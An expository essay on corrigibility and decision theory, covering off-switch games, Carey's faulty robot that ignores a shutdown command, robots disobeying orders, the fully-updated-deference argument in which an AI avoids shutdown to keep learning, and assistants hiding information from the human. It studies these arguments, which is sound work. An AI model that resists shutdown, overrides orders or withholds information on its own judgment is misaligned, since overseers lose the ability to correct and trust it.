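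A well-meaning agent can also end up hiding things because it has too few ways to communicate. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies assistants that share the human's goals and can affect what she sees. It proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes give her a less informative view, even when an otherwise equivalent action would have left her view intact, because hiding one fact can be the only way to convey a more important one. For instance, an assistant might remove a hotel's details from her list to tell her that the hotel is unsuitable. In the paper's experimental model, the incentive to do this grows as the assistant has more private information.

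### Telling the human everything

One remedy is for Rob to tell Alice everything it knows. In the file example, Rob only needs to say "legacy" or "modern" with each request. Alice then approves only compatible code, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers.

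The direction of the messages affects whether Rob should ask Alice before acting. Alice could instead tell Rob which version she has and let it decide alone, which would also be worth 2. Once Rob knows everything she knows, asking her is at best as good as acting without asking, and worse if it causes any delay.

Sending enough information is often easy for software. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million possible combinations, but Rob can report the actual one with twenty checkboxes. Rob can also leave out facts that wouldn't change Alice's answer, but may not know which facts those are, because that depends on what she knows and wants.

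Alice also needs time to read the message. With legacy code, Rob gets an average of 1 if it runs the code at once and 1.5 if it explains and asks first. If reading the explanation takes more than 0.5 worth of Alice's time, Rob should run the code without asking, however much it could have told her. Garber and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that asking for human feedback loses nothing.

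Finally, Alice must be able to judge what Rob tells her. Tong describes a chief executive with no technical background who supervises a coding agent. The agent finds that its planned change to the login system would expose a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. It can send her the whole analysis, but if she can't follow it, she is no better placed to decide than before. The agent could instead tell her that users will sometimes be unable to log in. She can weigh that, but she has to take the agent's word for it, so her veto no longer checks whether the agent has understood the code. (Emmons and colleagues add that if complete information makes a person more error-prone, even a helpful assistant may have a reason to tell her less.)

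In these models, the human can reasonably take the agent's word because they have the same goals. The agent acts without deferring to her only when this raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. Alice might, for example, want to know what runs on her computer even when the code works, and nothing in the payoff table gives Rob a reason to respect that.

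A designer could instead make the agent defer regardless of what each side knows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that an agent which ranks deference above its task will always wait for the human in a version of this game. In the file example, if Rob had no way to tell Alice about the code, always deferring would lower the expected payoff from 1.75 to 1.

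## A wrong model of the human, and an agent with nothing left to learn

In the examples so far, Rob has sometimes been overconfident, but it has always given the truth some probability. A *misspecified model* gives the truth no probability. Conditionalization can't fix this, because a credence that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent learns. An agent with such a model may learn a great deal from Alice's answers and still never reach the truth.

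Even an agent that starts out very uncertain can lose its reason to defer, because it becomes more certain as it learns. Whether that is a problem depends largely on whether its model was right to begin with.

### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that decides whether to follow a human's recommendations. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, the robot's programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

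| θ | Safe option | Risky option, true value | Risky option, value to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot always takes the risky option. It is unsure of θ and can learn about θ from the human's recommendation, but it prefers the risky option in either case. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which reduces the expected payoff by 2.5. Even if the human got 2 in every other game, those games would add only 1.9, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she recommends.

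Carey then adds a shutdown command, which the human can give once the robot has started on the risky option. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot thinks carrying on is worth at least 2, so it ignores the command. In terms of the off-switch game, E[U given veto] is positive whatever the veto reveals about θ. The human isn't at fault, and the robot correctly assumes that she makes a mistake less than 1 per cent of the time.

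She does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command. She can then recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. Her payoff is 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the command isn't available, a faulty robot will take that route, and her expected loss will again be 2.5.

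Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't cover this robot because they assume that its credences are correct given the evidence. A wrong prior, or a wrong rate for discounting the future, could do similar damage. Carey argues that a shutdown button should not depend on an error-free prior and reward function, because people usually press it when something else has already gone wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites the paper for the point that deference is fragile when the agent's model is wrong.

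The example shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common, since Carey chose the 10 per cent error rate and the payoffs. It also depends on the faulty robot being *certain* of its formula. Suppose instead that it gave a probability of 1 per cent to the sign being wrong, and thought that people order a shutdown by mistake 0.5 per cent of the time. Before the order, its credence in the dangerous case, with the wrong sign and θ equal to 1, would be 0.005. The human would almost certainly order a shutdown in that case, and would do so by mistake in 0.5 per cent of the others. After the order, the two explanations are equally likely. By the robot's own estimate, carrying on is worth about 28 on average in the other cases, so its expected utility is now

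0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 28 = −11,

and the robot shuts down.

A very small doubt is therefore enough, provided it is about the right thing. Carey is skeptical that designers could include every doubt that might matter. Exact reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which can also contain mistakes.

### Obedience and value

Carey's model adapts one from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which studies a human who gives orders. Giving orders is a stronger power than a veto because she also chooses what the robot should do instead. In the paper's simulations, each round offers ten actions, and each action has ten features, much as a hotel has a price, a noise level and a distance from the conference. The human's utility is a weighted sum of the features. She knows the weights, but she is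 noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes.

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the weights from all the orders it has received and then picks the action that looks best for the human. They measure how often the second robot obeys and how much more utility it obtains than the first.

The second robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. If it has the right model and updates correctly, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot. Under those conditions, it should obey every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns the weights, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. It eventually gains more from disobeying an erratic person, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders reveal less.

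These results change when the robot's model omits features that the human cares about. The robot then obeys less than it should, and can do worse than if it had always obeyed. If the model instead includes extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it would with the true model and still does better than a robot that always obeys.

Suppose Alice cares about price and noise, but Rob's model of her includes only price. She has chosen the cheaper hotel nine times, and now orders a more expensive one because the cheap one is above a nightclub. Rob can't represent that reason, so it treats the order as a mistake and books the cheap hotel. If Rob's model included wallpaper too, Rob might suppose that she liked the expensive hotel's wallpaper. It would be wrong about her reason but would book the hotel she wanted. A model with more features can explain more of her orders, which is why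 Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features.

Some orders would not be the best choice under any possible weights. Suppose Alice asks for a room on the middle floor of a three-storey hotel, and Rob's model allows only that she likes height or dislikes it. Either the top or the bottom floor is then always at least as good as the middle one. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never follows such an order, however often the human repeats it.

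How the robot estimates the weights also matters. The ideal robot starts from its prior and averages over all the possibilities. A simpler robot uses maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders most likely. If any robot that estimates weights would obey her first order, this one will too. Being wrong about how erratic she is also doesn't change its actions, because the error scales all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The ideal robot lacks this protection, so maximum likelihood can be the safer choice when the model might be wrong, even though it is worse in theory.

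Milli and colleagues use the simpler robot's habit of obeying first orders to detect missing features. The robot obeys ten orders as a trial and checks how many of them it would have obeyed had each been the first. If it wouldn't have obeyed nearly all of them, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

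Carey objects that the same faulty model may spoil the check. Suppose a robot's model treats shutting down and standing idle as the same action. Each time its operator orders a shutdown, the robot records that it predicted her order correctly. After the trial period, it relies on its model, and when she wants it to shut down, it stands idle instead.

Both papers report formal results from 2017 based on simple, invented preferences, and neither tests a robot working with real people. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that robots should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

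### When the right answer is on the list

A robot can also fail to learn what someone wants when it considers the right possibility but misreads her behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. Two blocks are already in place. Someone who wants A has to put the next block at the side, while someone who wants B can put it at the side or on top.

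The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone, choosing at random between equally good moves. If its credence in A is b and she puts a block at the side, that credence rises to 2b / (1 + b). A credence of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot still thinks B is more likely and adds the block that completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot also completes B. So if b is below one third, she can't get A whatever she does, even if the robot believes that she never makes mistakes.

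A robot can do better if it expects her to choose moves that show which shape she wants. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that move can't be misread, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning identifies the goal in one step for a certain class of games. Their example is tiny and the failure concerns a single move, but the robot that failed had the right shape on its list, and its mistake was in its model of how she acts.

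### Fully updated deference

Suppose now that Rob has a good model and spends years learning Alice's tastes. Its credences about a hotel follow a bell curve centred on 10 that narrows as it learns. The table shows how much Rob gains by deferring instead of booking outright, first for a perfectly rational Alice and then for a noisily rational one with β at 10.

| Standard deviation of Rob's credences | Gain if Alice is perfectly rational | Gain if she is noisily rational |
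|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.96 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 0.04 | −2.31 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.69 |

In the bottom row, Rob has nothing left to learn, so E[U given veto] is 10, the same as E[U]. A noisily rational Alice would refuse a hotel worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time, and Rob expects to lose 10 whenever she does.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute see this as an obstacle to using uncertainty to make an AI system accept correction. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out their argument using an example with three possible goals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells it with an AI that thinks people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch.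 The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips and now considers the other two goals equally likely.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI can get 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. People left to themselves would pursue the right goal less efficiently and get 60.

| What the AI does next | If people want red paperclips | If people want yellow staples | Expected utility |
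|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps making blue paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to red paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switches to yellow staples | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shuts down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out, then acts | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the AI would shut down, even though people are much less efficient than it is. In the last row, it stays on, loses 5 while finding out what people want, and then does what they want. The off-switch game leaves out this option.

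The AI will resist before it has finished learning if it expects to be able to learn what it needs. Resistance is worth more here than in the hotel example because a shutdown ends the AI's chance to learn and act later. If Alice vetoes one booking, Rob can still study her tastes and propose another hotel tomorrow.

A designer might try to remove the last option by making the AI believe it could never find out which goal is right. Arbital argues that this would also remove the AI's reason to shut down. In the example, the AI shuts down only because it thinks people's actions depend on what they want, and an AI that believes this can learn what people want by watching them.

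Giving the AI doubts that no evidence could settle doesn't help either. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that an agent is cautious because it expects to learn more about its goal, and that uncertainty alone doesn't make it cautious.

### Whether the refusal does any harm

The AI in the example refuses to shut down, but this may not be bad for people. If they want red paperclips or yellow staples, the refusal gets them 95 instead of 60. It harms them only if they want something else, and then the AI has made the same kind of error as Carey's faulty robot, because it gave no probability to their true preferences. So the example doesn't show that uncertainty fails when the model is right.

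Russell made a similar reply in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He was responding to a version in which all three goals involve paperclips, in different colours, and he objected that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out everything else. He argued that an AI with a broad prior will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the prior excludes people's exact preferences, the AI may settle on something close to them. If people then got 99.9 per cent of the utility that perfect knowledge would give them, they would probably still be far better off than on their own.

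Russell also pointed out that staying on and continuing to observe is an action that people may object to, for example if the AI is blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that they would allow it, the off-switch game applies to this action too, and the AI should let them decide. If the AI is certain that observing is harmless, he saw no problem.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently state would lead the AI to a goal far from human values, and that fully pursuing this goal would destroy everything people care about.

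Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent measures the utility people end up with. A small error in the model can cause a much larger loss, as when one wrong character made Carey's robot value an outcome at 54 instead of −50. So people could do badly even if the AI's model is nearly right.

Russell compares finding human values to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, because nobody can guess the answer but a correct method is short enough to write down. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule for learning human values would almost certainly be much simpler than the values themselves. An AI with such a rule would need no correction, but he says it still wouldn't let anyone shut it down. In the discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one commenter calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible" and thinks it would be fine.

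*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to let its principal correct it or shut it down, without resisting the principal or manipulating it. Researchers wanted it as protection in case they got the AI's values wrong. If uncertainty makes an AI safe only when its learning rule leads to the right values, designers still have to find that rule, and corrigibility was supposed to let them postpone that task. This seems to be the strongest form of Yudkowsky's case, and it doesn't depend on the paperclip example.

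*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces companion material for a book from Yudkowsky's institute, applies the argument to the learning rule itself. An AI could work out in advance where its rule will lead and then ignore people who say the rule contains a mistake. Similarly, Rob might listen when Alice says she dislikes a hotel, but not when she says Rob has been misinterpreting her refusals for years.

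Astral Codex Ten says the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's argument works if people's true preferences, or something that would serve them nearly as well, are among the possibilities the AI can learn. The AI must also read people's behaviour well enough to identify those preferences, which the block-building robot failed to do. Yudkowsky's argument works if either condition fails. Neither side can settle the question with toy examples, because whoever writes an example chooses which possibilities the AI can learn.

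For an AI to keep deferring even when its model of the human is wrong, it would need a doubt that learning doesn't remove. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the original idea of corrigibility as an AI that understands it may be flawed and keeps that understanding as it learns. This is hard because a useful AI must become confident about many things but never fully confident in certain parts of its own reasoning. A toy prior that never updates on some abstract belief is easy to write, but building this property into a realistic general-purpose reasoner would be an impressive achievement. Arbital adds that the AI would have to treat people's attempt to shut it down as evidence that its conclusions will be worse than theirs even after accounting for that evidence.

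## When a rational agent would turn down free information

An agent that doubts how it will react to evidence can have a reason not to look at it, so a lasting doubt about its own reasoning does not necessarily make an agent more willing to accept correction. By Good's theorem, an agent never expects to lose by learning something free before it chooses, provided that it has exact credences, maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization. The evidence must also be clear-cut, and looking at it must change nothing else. If one of these assumptions fails, an agent may prefer not to know something, such as Alice's opinion of a hotel.

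### Doubt about one's own reactions

Suppose Rob can take a bet that pays 1 if it wins and loses 1 if it doesn't, and Rob's credence in winning is 0.9. Betting now is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. Rob could first run a free test that predicts the result correctly 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability of each combination of prediction and outcome.

| | Test predicts a win | Test predicts a loss |
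|---|---|---|
| Bet would win | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Bet would lose | 0.005 | 0.095 |

If the test predicts a loss, Rob's credence in winning drops to 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32, and Rob declines the bet. Testing first is therefore worth 0.855 − 0.005 = 0.85.

Now suppose Rob thinks there is a probability r that it will react the wrong way, by declining after a good result and betting after a bad one. Reacting the wrong way is worth 0.045 − 0.095 = −0.05, so testing first is worth

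(1 − r) × 0.85 + r × (−0.05) = 0.85 − 0.9r.

This is less than 0.80 if r exceeds about 5.6 per cent, and Rob should then bet without testing.

Skyrms's prisoner of Khan was sure that he would update the wrong way. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that even a small chance of doing so can justify refusing free information. In one of his examples, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. The bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so she declines it. The tosses are independent, but Ann thinks there is a probability ε that seeing heads would make her 90 per cent confident of tails next, and that seeing tails would make her equally confident of heads. This mistake, the gambler's fallacy, would lead her to take the bet. Watching the first toss therefore has an expected value of −ε/2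 dollars, so she should look away however small ε is.

Useful information can be worth refusing too. In another of Neth's examples, the coin has an unknown bias, and seeing it land heads once would raise Ann's credence in heads next time to 2/3. A bet that wins or loses $1 would then be worth 1/3. But she might overreact and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −2 at a credence of 2/3. Watching the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. (Neth has Ann overreact to a credence of 0.9, where the two bets tie, so she has to become slightly more confident than that.)

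Neth proves that any doubt about whether an agent will update correctly, however slight, makes some free information harmful for some decision. Suppose a weather report should leave Ann's credence in rain at 0.5, but she might end up at 0.6. A bet that wins 45 if it rains and loses 55 if it doesn't would break even at a credence of 0.55. Before seeing the report, Ann wouldn't want to take this bet afterward, but she would take it if her credence ended up at 0.6. For any two different credences, there is a bet that breaks even somewhere between them. The proof assumes that Ann is no more likely to make a mistake in updating when the mistake would help her.

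Some lapses do no harm. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) describes Dan, who might forget the first toss and go back to his earlier credences. If he did, he would choose as if he had never seen the toss, so he loses nothing by watching it.

### Whether self-doubt is a defect

Neth doesn't think Ann is irrational. She may in fact conditionalize every time. But whether she does so next time depends on her brain, and a stroke could prevent it. Psychologists have documented the gambler's fallacy in many people, and she may remember committing it herself. If her credence in a lapse were 0, conditionalization would keep it at 0 even if she learned she had just taken a drug that makes the fallacy more likely.

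Ann's doubts about her later self are like the familiar doubts we have when another person makes the decision. Neth notes that Good's argument doesn't work for someone deciding whether *somebody else* should learn more before choosing, as Good discussed in 1974.

Neth also uses self-doubt to explain some sensible habits. A teacher may hide the names on essays before marking them because she expects to give a student's earlier A too much weight, even though she accepts that it is some evidence about the new essay. An investor may avoid checking share prices every day for the same reason. Neth grants that such habits can have other explanations, such as a dislike of bad news.

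Self-doubt does leave an agent open to exploitation. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth constructs a series of bets that guarantees a loss for an agent unsure of its updating, though each bet looks fair to it when offered. Many decision theorists treat a guaranteed loss as proof of irrationality, and Omohundro relied on a theorem of this sort. But Neth concludes that a guaranteed loss isn't always a sign of irrationality, because it is reasonable to allow for one's own mistakes. This seems right, since becoming certain that she updates correctly wouldn't stop Ann from making mistakes.

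An AI system has a further reason for doubt, because exact conditionalization can take too long to compute. With fifty yes-or-no facts, there are about a quadrillion combinations to add up unless the connections between the facts allow a shortcut. Neth cites a 1990 proof by Cooper that the problem is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain facts and the connections between them, so no known method is fast on every large case. Later work found that even approximating the answer is NP-hard. But these results concern the hardest cases. Rob could update instantly on a yes or no about one hotel, and the proofs don't show how often it would go wrong on harder problems.

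A designer could program an agent to be certain that it conditionalizes. But if the agent only approximates conditionalization, as Neth expects of real systems, that belief would be false. The agent would accept all free information and sometimes react badly to it.

### Advice and a binding veto

In the off-switch game, an agent that doubts it will read a human's answer correctly may choose not to consult her, even if she never makes a mistake. Neth takes the confident assistant, which expects 40 from booking outright and 40.5 from asking a reliable Alice, and supposes that it has probability ε of mistaking her yes for a no or her no for a yes. The assistant stops asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent, the same threshold as when Alice herself sends misleading signals.

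The best kind of switch does depend on who makes the mistakes. If Alice makes them, Rob does best with a switch that only sends it a message, because it can then ignore answers that are probably wrong. If Rob makes them, it does best with a switch that works without its interpretation, such as a booking system that takes Alice's answer directly and pays for the room only if she approves. Rob then has nothing to misread, so deferring is worth the full 40.5 however large ε is. An agent that trusts its principal more than itself therefore has a reason to prefer a binding veto to advice.

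Rob also has more reason to ask Alice when it doubts its *past* reasoning. If it suspects that it misread her old emails, it should be less certain about the hotel, which usually makes her answer more useful.

Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will defer. Strong assumptions, such as that the system is certain it will update by conditionalizing, allow interesting proofs but may not hold for real systems. Little follows from the weaker assumptions that fit more systems.

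Weak assumptions are enough, however, to justify accepting a binding veto held by a perfectly reliable human, because deferring gives the better of U and 0 in every case. An agent doesn't need exact credences or a particular attitude to risk to see that it can't do worse by deferring. So as long as asking changes nothing else, a failure of Good's theorem weakens the case for accepting a veto only if the human's answer might be wrong or the agent has to interpret it. Real principals make mistakes, so the other assumptions still matter.

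### Credences that are not exact

Rob may have no idea how likely it is that an unfamiliar hotel has a lift. He could allow a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.9, instead of settling on one number. Philosophers call this an *imprecise credence* and represent it as a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact credence. Rob holds an opinion, such as "a lift is more likely than not", only if every function in the set agrees with it.

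Evidence can widen such a range. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, in which Jack has a fair coin and knows whether a certain claim is true. Rob knows nothing about the claim, so its credence in it covers everything between 0 and 1. Jack paints over both faces of the coin, then writes "true" on one and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side.

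Suppose Rob can bet on the toss, winning 3 on heads and losing 1 on tails. Before Rob sees the result, every function in its set gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If Rob then sees "true" facing up, it knows the coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Its credence in heads therefore becomes its credence in the claim, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if "false" faces up, because the coin has then landed heads if and only if the claim is false. This widening is called *dilation*.

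A worst-case chooser judges each option by the lowest expected utility that any function in its set assigns to it. If Rob chooses this way, it will rate the bet at about −1 after seeing the coin and decline it, whichever word faces up. Rob knows this beforehand. Looking would therefore lead Rob to turn down a bet worth 1, so it should be willing to give up almost that much utility to avoid looking.

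Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails for imprecise agents under the plausible existing decision theories. Some of these theories, such as maximality, are milder than the worst-case rule. Maximality rejects an option only if the same alternative is better under every function in the set, so Rob could either take the bet or decline it after seeing the coin. Molinari reports Bradley and Steele's finding that a version of maximality for decisions in stages always permits an agent to accept free information, though it may also permit the agent to pay to avoid it. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent is trying to predict.

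Some theorists count this against imprecise credences. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who wrote in 2008 that Bayesian decision theory with a single, suitably well-behaved prior was the only theory they knew of that never lets an agent pay to avoid free data. Neth replies that even this theory lets agents avoid free data if they doubt their own updating, so the comparison counts less against imprecise credences than it seems to.

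Molinari defends imprecise agents by extending total trust, the condition under which a principal would let an expert decide for her, to imprecise credences. He proves that an imprecise agent always trusts its better-informed self in this sense. If Rob supposes that its informed self would find a gamble worth taking according to every probability function in its set, Rob finds it worth taking too.

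This reply doesn't solve the coin problem for a worst-case chooser. Once Rob has seen the painted face, the functions in its set disagree about the bet, so its informed self has no definite preference for Rob to defer to. In Molinari's account of a choice between two options, the agent then keeps the option it started with, but worst-case Rob drops the bet. Molinari acknowledges that supporters of the worst-case rule may reject his notion of a gamble worth taking, and he points to independent reasons for rejecting the rule.

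Rob's loss therefore comes from how it chooses when it is undecided. If it stuck to its earlier choice unless the evidence gave it a definite reason to change, it would lose nothing by looking at the coin. Imprecise credences seem a reasonable response to scarce evidence, but paying to avoid seeing the coin looks more like a defect in the worst-case rule.

How imprecision affects a veto depends on what the agent is imprecise about. Suppose a hotel is worth either 3 or −1 to Alice, with a probability of 0.5 each, and her answer is right with probability s. Booking outright is worth 1, and deferring is worth

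0.5 × s × 3 − 0.5 × (1 − s) × 1 = 2s − 0.5.

If Rob thinks s is exactly 0.8, deferring is worth 1.1, so Rob asks. If Rob knows only that s is between 0.6 and 1, deferring is worth 0.7 under a worst-case rule, so Rob books without asking.

Suppose Rob is sure that Alice never makes mistakes, but knows only that the probability of a good hotel is between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the worst-case rule, booking scores 0.2 and deferring scores 0.9, so Rob asks Alice. A designer who wants a cautious agent has to specify whether it should be cautious about the action, which makes it consult its principal more, or about the principal's reliability, which makes it consult her less.

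### Extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory that lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a bet with two outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worse one and adds a fraction of the difference between them. An expected utility maximizer uses p, the probability of the better outcome, as the fraction, while a risk-averse agent uses a smaller one, such as p². With more outcomes, an agent who uses p² works up from the worst and weights each improvement by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

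Rob can take a bet that wins or loses 1, and has a credence of 0.9 in winning. A risk-averse Rob that uses p² values the bet at −1 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.62. The table shows what happens if Rob can first run a free test. The numbers are made up to illustrate the theory.

| Reliability of the test | Credence in winning after a bad result | Rob's choice after a bad result | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
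| 70% | 0.79 | Bet | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.69 | Decline | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.50 | Decline | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.32 | Decline | 0.72 |

Rob should refuse the 80 per cent test. After a bad result, its credence in winning would be 0.69, and it would value the bet at −1 + 0.69² × 2, which is slightly below 0, so it would decline. Seen in advance, this plan gives Rob 1 with probability 0.72, 0 with probability 0.26 and −1 with probability 0.02. Rob has a probability of 0.98 of getting at least 0, so it values the plan at

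−1 + 0.98² + 0.72² = 0.48.

An expected utility maximizer would bet even after the bad result, so it would get 0.80 with or without this test. Neth explains that agents who care especially about the worst case give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence. In this example, Rob has an 18 per cent chance of getting a bad result on a bet that would have won. The 70 per cent test does no harm because it is too weak to change Rob's choice, and the two most reliable tests prevent enough losses to be worthwhile.

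Ahmed and Salow show in *Don't Look Now* that the problem doesn't depend on Buchak's formula. In their example, a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and four gambles pay the following amounts in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Number is 1 | Number is 2 to 11 | Number is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, because a small chance of 5 million seems better than a slightly larger chance of 1 million. They also prefer D to C, because D is a certain million. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences. C and D are A and B with an extra million for any number above 11, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. This conflict is called the Allais paradox.

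Suppose someone with these preferences can find out whether the number is above 11 before she chooses. If it is, her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, C becomes the same gamble as A, and D the same as B. If she would then go for the 5 million, she would choose B in the first decision, though she prefers A without the information. If she would then take the million, she would choose C in the second decision, though she prefers D without the information. So in at least one of the two decisions, she has a reason not to find out.

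Ahmed and Salow take no side on whether these preferences are rational. They cite an odd consequence of the rival view, on which people are cautious because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. If such a person always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, expected utility theory implies that she should also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. But a person with Allais preferences might pay a bookmaker to keep free information from her. Ahmed and Salow report, without endorsing it, some philosophers' reply that she won't meet a bookmaker who knows her preferences so well, and would avoid one if she did.

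Neth points out that many people are sensitive to risk and might want their AI systems to be as well. Extra caution about bad outcomes therefore seems reasonable, although it can have the awkward consequence of leading an agent to turn down free information.

This kind of caution has little effect on whether Rob accepts a binding veto. Suppose the bet is a hotel worth 1 or −1 to Alice, and her answer replaces the test. An expected utility maximizer will accept her veto if she is right at least 90 per cent of the time. Risk-averse Rob will accept it if she is right at least about 89 per cent of the time, because a veto sometimes replaces a loss with 0.

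The difference appears when Alice is right 80 per cent of the time. Neither agent would then accept a binding veto. The expected utility maximizer would still be willing to hear her opinion, since it can ignore what she says. Risk-averse Rob would rather not hear her opinion, because Rob expects to give up the booking if she objects.

### Evidence with blurred edges

Good's proof assumes that the things an agent might learn form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "Alice said yes" and "Alice said no" form a partition if she has to give one answer or the other. Ahmed and Salow adapt a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which this assumption fails.

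An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at the clock can judge the position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she becomes about 67 per cent confident that the position is even, though it is odd. If the position is even, a glance makes her equally confident that it is odd.

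Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, each bet has an expected value of −10 cents, so she buys neither. If she looks, she will buy the wrong one and lose 60 cents. She knows this in advance, so she should not look.

She can't correct for the problem after looking, because she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers would object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that this is far from obvious, and that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on it. Their example requires her to be quite unsure of the hand's exact position. If a glance made her at least 50 per cent confident of the true number, she could look safely.

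The observer reasons well, but her eyesight is limited. An AI system may be able to avoid this problem by updating on an exact record of its sensor readings. Neth, citing Das's work on evidence that doesn't form a partition, treats a bad phone line this way, so that Rob learns only that it *sounds like* Alice said yes. Evidence is less likely to be blurred when it comes from a one-word answer than from a sigh or a long pause.

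Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that still holds for the clock and for Allais preferences. They argue that a rational agent will make its action *depend on* the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Rob can make a booking depend on Alice's answer in four ways: he can book whatever she says, not book whatever she says, book only if she says yes, or book only if she says no. Choosing from all four can't be worse than choosing only whether to book, because the first two options already give Rob that choice.

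Rob can make the booking depend on Alice's answer without learning it. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a computer that places a bet based on a fact about a coin that the bettor may never learn. A booking system that takes Alice's answer directly would work the same way. Accepting her veto means choosing to book only if she says yes, so Rob can have good reason to accept it even if it would rather not hear her opinion first. If she is unreliable enough, Rob will still prefer to book regardless of her answer.

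### When looking is itself evidence

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases where an agent learns something from its own decision to look. Suppose Rob can choose a black box or a white one, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she predicted that Rob would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that Rob wouldn't. The other box is empty, and Rob gives each prediction a probability of 0.5.

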